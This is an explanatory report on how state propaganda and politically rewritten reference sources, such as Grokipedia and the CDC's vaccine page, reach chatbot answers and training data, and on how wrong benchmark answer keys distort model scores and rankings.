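Alyukov and colleagues thought Pravda was unlikely to be targeting data voids, because the network copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover them. However, this copying will also fill voids that nobody targeted. The two explanations are therefore compatible, because a lack of reliable pages makes a chatbot vulnerable and propagandists supply the text it finds.

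The problem may also be worse in languages with less text. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Alyukov and colleagues used only English prompts.

### Audits of newer chatbots

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18 to 35 percent in a year. In 2024, most chatbots declined many questions about the news, but by August 2025 they answered every one, often using web search.

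NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots in July for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They asked about each of 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48 percent in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Some of this improvement may be because the new test left out malign prompts. The chatbots also did better than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search engines.

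Another 2026 audit, by the British think tank Demos, used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenaries. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), 16.6 percent of answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected the claims. OpenAI objected that the OpenAI model tested had been retired and had never powered the public ChatGPT.

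GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rates, because its questions came only from known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims in 70 percent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 percent. These figures include answers in which the model named the source and questioned the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it (about 20 percent of all its answers), and Mistral in 48 percent (about 34 percent of all its answers).

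When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and said it could not find independent confirmation. In eight answers to the same question, Mistral sometimes presented the capture as fact and sometimes said there was no evidence for it.

Blocking known propaganda sites has had limited success. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of questions whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13), though the test was too small to rule out an effect. Such lists may fail partly because mainstream sites also carry propaganda. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most pages that supported Russian propaganda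 for this reason.

These audits show that chatbots can repeat planted claims, but not how often users receive such answers. Google told NPR that questions like those in its test are rare. AI companies could settle this by publishing aggregate data on what people ask.

### What has reached pretraining?

DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is a tiny part of Common Crawl, whose monthly releases each contain about 2 billion pages, but a small number of documents can matter on subjects that few others cover. Developers also filter the archive. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network from its training data.

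To see whether propaganda had survived such filtering, DFRLab gave the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 the first sentence of a 2023 RT article about supposed US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. In the same test, it did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Doppelgänger's main site. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether newer models have learned from that network. Memorizing an article also does not mean that a model will repeat its claims when asked a question.

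Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined a much larger source of state-controlled text. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that promotes official ideology. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

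The researchers then tested whether commercial models had memorized such text by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

The researchers also continued pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web text had weaker effects in the same direction, so part of the shift came from Chinese text in general. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that the experiment may have exaggerated the effect, because recently added documents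 have more influence on a model.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. In a study by Waight and colleagues, nine annotators compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The team then studied 37 countries that were each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. Answers in the local language were more favorable to the government than answers in English where the press was less free, but differed little where it was freest. Messing, a member of the team, repeated the analysis with newer models for 38 countries and found a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and how much more the local-language answers favored the government.

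This correlation alone cannot establish the cause, because countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The China experiments make it more plausible that training data affects the answers. But the study measured how favorable the answers were, not whether they were false, and it found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models.

It is well established that planted falsehoods can reach chatbots' answers through retrieval, particularly on subjects with few reliable pages. There is also good evidence that state-controlled text enters pretraining data and that models memorize some of it, and fairly strong evidence that this text makes their answers more favorable to governments. Nobody has yet shown that Pravda's articles changed a large commercial model's answers when it cannot search the web.

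## What happens when encyclopedias and official sources are themselves disputed?

Developers can block a propaganda site once they have a more reliable source to check it against, which for many facts is Wikipedia or a government website. When Meta built the corpus for its first Llama model in 2023, it trained a classifier to recognize the kind of page that Wikipedia articles cite, and discarded crawled pages that the classifier rejected. Wikipedia itself made up 4.5 percent of the training mix. Researchers also use Wikipedia as an answer key. FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark from 2018, contains about 185,000 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and marked as supported, refuted or undecidable.

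Government pages also serve as references for health advice, statistics and law, partly because only US government bodies can register a .gov address. Rewriting one of these reference pages can affect the text a model is given, which other pages pass a filter and which answers count as correct.

### The dispute over Wikipedia's neutrality

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which the company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides whether to make the changes readers suggest. Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and an extension of "legacy media propaganda". PolitiFact reporter Tuquero (2025) writes that he promised Grokipedia would surpass Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

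The complaint that Wikipedia is biased has some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites research that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia articles to associate right-of-center public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-center ones. It also cites the argument that Wikipedia's editors are mostly Western, young, white and male, and often use sources by similar people. However, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) points to evidence that an early slant in Wikipedia's political articles weakened over time.

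Critics object most to the list in which Wikipedia's editors rate the reliability of news outlets. Quillette (2026), a magazine that has fared badly on the list, complains that editors consider Al Jazeera "generally reliable" on almost all topics although Qatar's government funds it. It also notes that Wikipedia articles cite Tasnim, a banned outlet with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, more than 29,000 times. Any slant in the list would have a systematic effect, because thousands of articles draw on the same approved outlets. But the outlets' politics alone are not enough to judge whether the list is slanted, because excluding more right-leaning than left-leaning outlets would be biased only if the excluded outlets were as accurate as the approved ones.

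The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, responded to Grokipedia's launch by pointing to Wikipedia's public policies and volunteer oversight, and said that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist". Anyone can read a Wikipedia article's edit history and the arguments behind it, so outsiders can find and challenge bias, though the better argument may not win.

### How Grokipedia differs

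Much of Grokipedia is copied from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), the first full comparison of the two sites, found that 56 percent of the Grokipedia articles it collected carried Wikipedia's license and were on average 90 percent similar to the originals. It also found that articles without the license were 77 percent similar, and were 13 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted. Musk's supporters reject that blacklist, so this result alone will not persuade them. Grokipedia also relied more than Wikipedia on academic and government sources, and less on news.

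Because Grokipedia copied articles from Wikipedia, agreement between the two is weak evidence that a claim is true. A mistake in Wikipedia may appear in both. A developer who removes near-duplicates from a corpus might also keep Grokipedia's copy of an article and drop the original.

Yasseri and Mohammadi compared the political leaning of Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's sources. Of the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles, 17,790 had a Grokipedia counterpart and at least 500 words on both sites. For each of these pairs, they averaged the political leanings of the news outlets each article cited, counting an outlet once per citation, and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's.

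| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 7,662 | 6,281 |
| References per 1,000 words | 20.8 | 35.0 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 14.5 | 10.7 |
| Leaning of news sources in the least similar articles | 25% left | 31% left |

Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that Grok had extensively rewritten 66 percent of the articles studied. Grokipedia and Wikipedia both drew mostly on left-leaning news sources overall, but Grokipedia's sources shifted to the right on religion, history, literature and art. The peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

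The shift is modest, since even the least similar Grokipedia articles still cited news outlets that leaned left on average. The measure also leaves out academic and government sources, which Grokipedia uses more. Dolan (2026) points out in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* that the study's similarity scores cannot verify facts. An article could cite more conservative newspapers and become either more or less accurate.

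Some checks of individual articles give evidence about accuracy. Tuquero found that Grokipedia's information and sourcing were error-prone where its entries differed from Wikipedia's. Prospect, a British magazine, compared the two sites' entries on the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory about immigration, and judged Grokipedia's vastly more sympathetic to it. But reporters tend to check subjects where they expect problems, so we cannot estimate the site's overall error rate from these examples.

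Vlahos and colleagues tested the neutrality of Wikipedia and Grokipedia by giving four AI judges both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. The judges rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". They rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia particularly favored politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia favored those from socially liberal ones.

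All four judges, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, although Grok found the smallest gap. They disagreed widely about the amount of bias. Claude rated only 25 percent of articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9 percent neutral, and Claude alone accounted for more than half of the "biased" ratings. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favored Wikipedia. When they repeated the test on 100 pairs without the definition, 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

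### Five months without corrections

An encyclopedia also has to keep up with events. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that suggestions to Grokipedia had been waiting for more than six weeks, although Grok had previously decided most suggestions within minutes. They suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted an uncontroversial suggestion. It said that SpaceX had first sold shares to the public on June 12, and it got stuck too.

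They then examined 34,519 pages with a total of 225,496 suggested edits. In the three months before their August article, Grok had not accepted or rejected any suggestions, and 13,002 were still waiting. To find out whether Grok was changing articles without using the public queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24. None of the text had changed. If Grok had been changing even 1 percent of pages, the chance of finding no changes in a random sample of 480 would have been less than 1 percent (0.99⁴⁸⁰). Archived pages are not a random sample, but they are probably more popular than average, and an active encyclopedia would be expected to update popular pages first.

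A benchmark that took its answer key from Grokipedia that July would have marked "SpaceX is a public company" as wrong. The site's edit log was also an unreliable record of which facts Grok had accepted. After a mass rewrite in March, the site could no longer find the passages that many old suggestions referred to, and it relabeled accepted edits as rejected. Nine of ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

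Human suggestions were already a minority before the halt, with Grok and a related automated editor submitting 57.8 percent of the requests in the sample. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported in February that Grok was mainly approving its own proposals. When the same model writes an article, proposes a correction and reviews it, an error it does not recognize can survive all three steps.

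CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on September 30 that Grok had resumed processing readers' suggestions for Grokipedia. Version 0.3 followed within days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). The studies of Grokipedia's sources and neutrality all used earlier versions, so their numbers may no longer hold.

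### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an analysis by a company that tracks search results, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia. Grokipedia therefore received 1.4 percent of the combined citations. But Wikipedia had 1,615 times as much traffic and only 70 times as many citations, so relative to traffic, Grokipedia was cited about 23 times as often as Wikipedia.

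ChatGPT used Grokipedia more than that overall share suggests. In an earlier Ahrefs test of 13.6 million prompts, Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses, or about 2 percent, and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million, or 21 percent. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* relays these figures from The Verge, along with analysts' observations that the questions that led to Grokipedia were often niche or highly specific. A chatbot may find few other pages on such subjects. ChatGPT also tended to list Grokipedia among its first sources, while Google's AI Overviews usually cited it alongside several others.

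Citation counts miss cases where a chatbot uses Grokipedia without crediting it. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* describes a test by The Guardian in which ChatGPT apparently did this. But the counts may also be out of date. Stan Ventures (2026), a marketing firm, reported that chatbots cited Grokipedia much less after Google ranked the site's pages lower in search results in February and March.

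### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Grokipedia is new, and developers can decline to trust it, but the CDC had been a standard reference for decades when it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism on November 19, 2025. Kennedy, the health secretary, told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change. According to KFF Health News, nobody asked the CDC's developmental disability group for input.

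*Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, by the fact-checking site FactCheck.org, examines the revised page's argument that nobody has ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. The page was right that studies of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were observational, meaning researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children without randomly assigning them to groups. Random assignment would be unethical because it would leave some children unprotected against dangerous diseases. The page was also right that researchers had not tested every infant vaccine separately, but they had tested the suspected causes, such as a mercury-based preservative and aluminum, and repeatedly found no link.

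That argument would apply to anything, since studies can't prove that an effect is exactly zero, only that any effect must be too small to detect. A Danish study of more than 1.2 million children found no association between aluminum in vaccines and autism. The CDC's page cited two of the study's supplementary results that appeared to suggest otherwise. But the study's secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, about 27 would look significant even if aluminum had no effect.

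A spokesman for Kennedy's department called the revision a "common-sense update" that reflected "gold standard science". The argument was still at the top of the page on July 23, 2026, according to *Let's Talk About the CDC's Warning on Vaccine Safety* (Pezzulo, 2026). Funk reported the next day that the agency's changes to the page had nevertheless satisfied Senator Cassidy enough for him to support the nominee for CDC director.

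### What a filter that trusts .gov would do

A filter that scores pages by their domain would give both versions of the CDC's page the same high score. Technical choices unrelated to medicine then determine how much of each version reaches a model. For example, a developer might combine 60 monthly snapshots of the web that each contain the page, 48 from before the change and 12 from after.

| What the developer keeps | Copies of the old text | Copies of the new text |
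|---|---|---|
| Every copy | 48 | 12 |
| One copy of each distinct version | 1 | 1 |
| Only the latest copy of each page | 0 | 1 |

Removing duplicates is normally good practice, but here it gives a position the agency held for years no more weight than the one that replaced it. Keeping only the latest copy of a page is sensible for tax rates, but here it removes the correct text entirely. Many other documents about vaccines would remain in the corpus, so this page alone is unlikely to decide what a large model learns. It would affect a chatbot more if the chatbot retrieves only a few official pages.

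The change could reverse a benchmark ranking. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, ten of them on vaccines and autism, and an answer key drawn from .gov pages. Model A answers that there is no link and scores 85 percent. Model B answers that the question is open and scores 84.5 percent. If the maintainer updates the key from the CDC's page, A falls to 84 percent and B rises to 85.5, although neither model has changed. Someone looking only at the totals would conclude that B was more accurate.

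Adding more official sources would not necessarily help, because Kennedy oversees several health agencies and a change of policy can reach all their websites. Agreement among them is therefore not independent confirmation. Dropping all government pages would go too far, because it would also discard population counts, court rulings and medical pages that nobody has altered for political reasons. American doctors have also had to decide whether to keep relying on official sources. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many pediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine information, and some write their own.

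The White House has meanwhile built America.gov, a chatbot launched on September 29, 2026, and advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs. Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported both correct and incorrect answers. This kind of test cannot separate the effect of a revised page from the model's other errors. To isolate that effect, researchers could ask one model the same question twice, first with the old CDC page in its prompt and then with the new one.

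### Government rules on truth and neutrality

Governments can also set requirements for AI models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

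Supporters of the order can point to real failures. The order mentions a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Google had paused the Gemini chatbot's picture feature in 2024 after complaints about such changes. The errors were systematic and came from the developer's attempt to make pictures more diverse. Supporters can also argue that a government may choose what it buys, and that private customers remain free to use other models.

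Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, see the order as an attempt to use federal contracts to censor AI models. The order names only one example of a dogma, one that comes from the administration's opponents. Companies may also find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government, so the rule could affect private users too.

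The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mainly on contract terms and documents. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, instructions for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as test results or the model's standing instructions. The guidance does not list correct answers, so each agency must judge whether a disputed answer is truthful.

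A health official could cite the CDC's page and complain that a chatbot fails to acknowledge uncertainty when it denies any link between vaccines and autism. The vendor could reply that the reliable evidence is not contradictory. The order does not define "reliable", so both could claim to be following it.

China's rules go further and apply to services for the general public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A single passage bans both false and harmful information and content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. An earlier draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". The final text calls for effective measures to improve accuracy, a standard providers can meet even if their models make occasional errors.

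Unlike the American guidance, the Chinese system uses test questions. A technical document from February 2024, later the basis for a national standard, tells providers to compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In testing, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

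The Chinese government says the rules protect national security and the public while encouraging the technology. Some of them, such as the ban on false information, address problems that other countries share. The main objection is that political acceptability and accuracy are different. A truthful account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could fail the test, while a refusal to discuss it could pass. If developers use such results as ground truth in training, they will teach the model to withhold a well-documented fact. The state-scripted news in Chinese training data is unlikely to supply that fact.

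## How often are benchmark answer keys wrong, and how much does it matter?

Benchmarks also contain ordinary mistakes, such as arithmetic errors in the answer key and questions that leave out a necessary fact. These mistakes matter more as models improve, because a model that rarely errs loses most of its points to them.

### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose that 12 percent of a benchmark's keys are wrong and that a model truly answers 98 percent of the questions correctly. Assume that wrong keys are equally common on easy and hard questions, and that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The model then earns points only when both it and the key are right, so it scores 0.88 × 0.98, or about 86 percent. Of the 13.8 points it loses, 12, or about 87 percent, are on questions with wrong keys.

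| True accuracy | Score | Share of apparent errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.8% | 25% |
| 80% | 70.4% | 41% |
| 90% | 79.2% | 58% |
| 98% | 86.2% | 87% |
| 100% | 88.0% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, wrong keys lower every score but leave the models in the same order. The order can change if a model matches some of the wrong keys, for instance because its training data included the benchmark. A model that got 90 percent of the correctly keyed questions right and had memorized all the wrong keys would score 91.2 percent, ahead of a perfect model.

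### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

When models do too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from questions that current models fail. But a model also appears to fail when the answer key is wrong, so this filter tends to keep questions with wrong keys. For example, a benchmark maker might start with 1,000 draft questions, 20 of them (2 percent) with wrong keys, and keep only those that a model fails. If the model never matches a wrong key, all 20 remain. A model that is 80 percent accurate on the 980 good questions fails 196 of them, so wrong keys make up 9 percent of the finished benchmark. If the model is 95 percent accurate, only 49 good questions remain, and the share of wrong keys rises to 29 percent.

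| Accuracy of the filtering model | Good questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | about 10 | 20 | 67% |

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labeled by the object they show. People have relabeled its 50,000 validation images, and 11.1 percent of the original labels turned out to be wrong. The share was 28 percent among images that one common classifier got wrong, and 61 percent among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11 percent of those 1,892 were correctly labeled photographs of a single object, the kind of hard image a benchmark maker would want.

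The assumption that models never match a wrong key was too strong. ImageNet had about 5,400 wrong labels, and the filter kept only images whose label none of the 66 classifiers gave. About a fifth of the mislabeled images survived. At least one classifier gave the same wrong label for each of the others, perhaps because the classifiers had trained on ImageNet's labels and learned some of its mistakes. Wrong labels were still more common among the surviving images than in the full set, because fewer than 2 percent of the correctly labeled images survived.

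People can remove many of these errors afterward. ImageNet-A is another benchmark built from images that a classifier had mislabeled, but human annotators then selected clear pictures of single objects. When Guo had a sample relabeled, 10 percent of the labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, also filtered out questions that models could answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its 2,500 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models of the time, and a short-answer question qualified only if every model failed. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed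 this filter. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped select the final questions, but the makers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

Because so few drafts passed the filter, a small error rate among the drafts could become a large one in the exam. If 3 percent of drafts had wrong keys, all of those passed the filter, and reviewers later removed good and bad questions at the same rate, about 16 percent of the exam's keys would be wrong. Nobody has published the actual error rate among the drafts.

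In July 2025, FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI tools for research, reported that 29 percent (plus or minus 3.7) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of vetted questions. One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that published figures for Earth's noble gases leave it out, and that it is probably not a gas.

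The exam's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answer keys. Phan and colleagues report that the figure would have been 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to count a question as disputed, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. This difference in method makes the two results more compatible than they look.

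It is less clear which method comes closer to the truth. Discussion can keep reviewers from rejecting a correct key, and in several cases one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. But the discussion included the people who wrote the questions, and they had a reason to defend their keys. The makers also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. Those answers may be true, but outsiders have no good way to check them.

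The makers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4 percent for the whole exam. They had students from leading US universities solve a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar problems, and then audited a second sample of 200. If the estimate comes from the second sample alone, its margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of all 2,500 questions by a team at Alibaba. The team consulted outside experts and answers from several AI models, and its own experts made the final decisions. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys.

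The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many text-only items had a changed question or key. On those items, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent. On all text-only items, it rose from 33.4 to 43.3 percent. If the changed items explain the whole overall gain, they made up about 26 percent of the text-only exam (9.95/38.04). The same calculation for the other models gives 24 to 29 percent. The wrong keys had also made the models look overconfident. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

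| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology answers that conflict with published research | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Disputed biology, chemistry and health questions, after discussion | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | The same questions, if one dissenting reviewer is enough | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | Disputed questions in all subjects | 15.4% |
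| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions with a changed question or key (estimated from scores) | about 26% |

Some of the corrections are debatable too. One concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of the drafts would be accepted if both models were identical. The original answer was less than 100 percent, because graphics chips can round the two calculations differently. The revised answer is exactly 100 percent, which is right for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer may observe less than that in practice. The team also used AI answers as evidence, so some revised answers may be biased toward those that models tend to give, which would inflate the gains.

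### The physics audit

In September 2026, a team led by researchers at Yale University published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an audit of six physics benchmarks. Faculty members and graduate researchers determined whether answers had been marked wrong because of a defective question or key, a grader that rejected a correct answer, or a real mistake by the model. The table covers the four benchmarks for which the team started from answers that the original grader had rejected, all from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

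| Benchmark | Failures audited | Question or key | Grader | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

The question, key or grader was at fault in 148 of 152 cases on the first three benchmarks, which draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. One PRISM-Physics question was about how long an electron took to reach a detector, but it included no distance or speed. The model answered that the time was impossible to determine, while the key gave 33 nanoseconds. On PHYBench, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the automatic grader gave it no credit because the key had the same value written as √6*P*/18.

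The researchers then removed or repaired the flawed questions and tested the models again with a common grader.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
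| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

For the first four benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so they could not tell how often the model had earned a point by matching a wrong key. They found flaws in 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, or 43 percent, but the questions they did not check may contain more.

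The scores before and after also cover different questions. A score of 47.3 percent on the original 202 exam questions is about 95.5 correct answers. If all of these were among the 116 questions that remained, the model would have scored 82 percent without any new correct answers. Removing questions the model got wrong can therefore explain the entire rise to 78.7 percent. The higher score is a better measure of the model's ability only if the auditors were right that the removed questions were flawed.

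There are some reasons to doubt the reviewers' judgments on these four benchmarks. The reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review alongside each question, which may have influenced them. When two reviewers labeled the same question, they disagreed in 56 of 196 cases, or 29 percent, and a third reviewer had to decide. But 34 of these disputes were about whether to blame the grader or the question, and only 22, or 11 percent of all cases, were about whether the model was at fault.

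CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, provides cleaner evidence. Experts repaired 29 of the questions and removed one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 26 percentage points. Some repairs added missing assumptions, which may have made those questions easier as well as clearer.

CritPt's makers keep its answers secret, so the auditors worked out their own for 56 of the 70 questions. The model scored 82.6 percent against these answers, even before any repairs to the questions. Most of the gap between that score and the reported 32.3 percent therefore came from the answers or the grading, although the 14 unaudited questions may be harder. Anthropic separately obtained corrections to 31 CritPt questions, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4 percent on the corrected version.

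### When corrections change the ranking

Flawed keys and graders can also affect which model ranks first. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5 percent, Claude Fable 5 39.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, in last place, 26.5. The corrections erased Gemini's 20-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol, which came first with 90.2 percent, just ahead of Gemini with 89.9 and Claude with 87.6.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score of the models compared, but rose to second place after researchers revised the invalid questions. Rankings of top models are especially vulnerable to such errors, because these models make so few real mistakes that a handful of bad questions can decide their order.

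Corrections do not always matter this much. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that one model failed to classify even after zooming in. Of the images taken from ImageNet, 32 percent had no correct label. When Guo scored models against the objects that people had found in these images, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1 percentage point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

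### Finding wrong keys automatically

Experts can check only a small part of the thousands of questions in use, so researchers have developed ways to find suspicious labels automatically. One early method, confident learning, flags an example when a classifier trained on similar data assigns high probability to a different label. Northcutt and colleagues used it in 2021 to find errors in ten popular test sets, and showed that even a small share of wrong labels can change which model scores highest. In a later project, MMLU-Redux, people re-annotated questions from MMLU and found enough errors to change the ranking of language models.

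Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a technique from human exams. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question from a record of who answered what correctly. The four-parameter version gives the probability that a model with ability θ matches the key as

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

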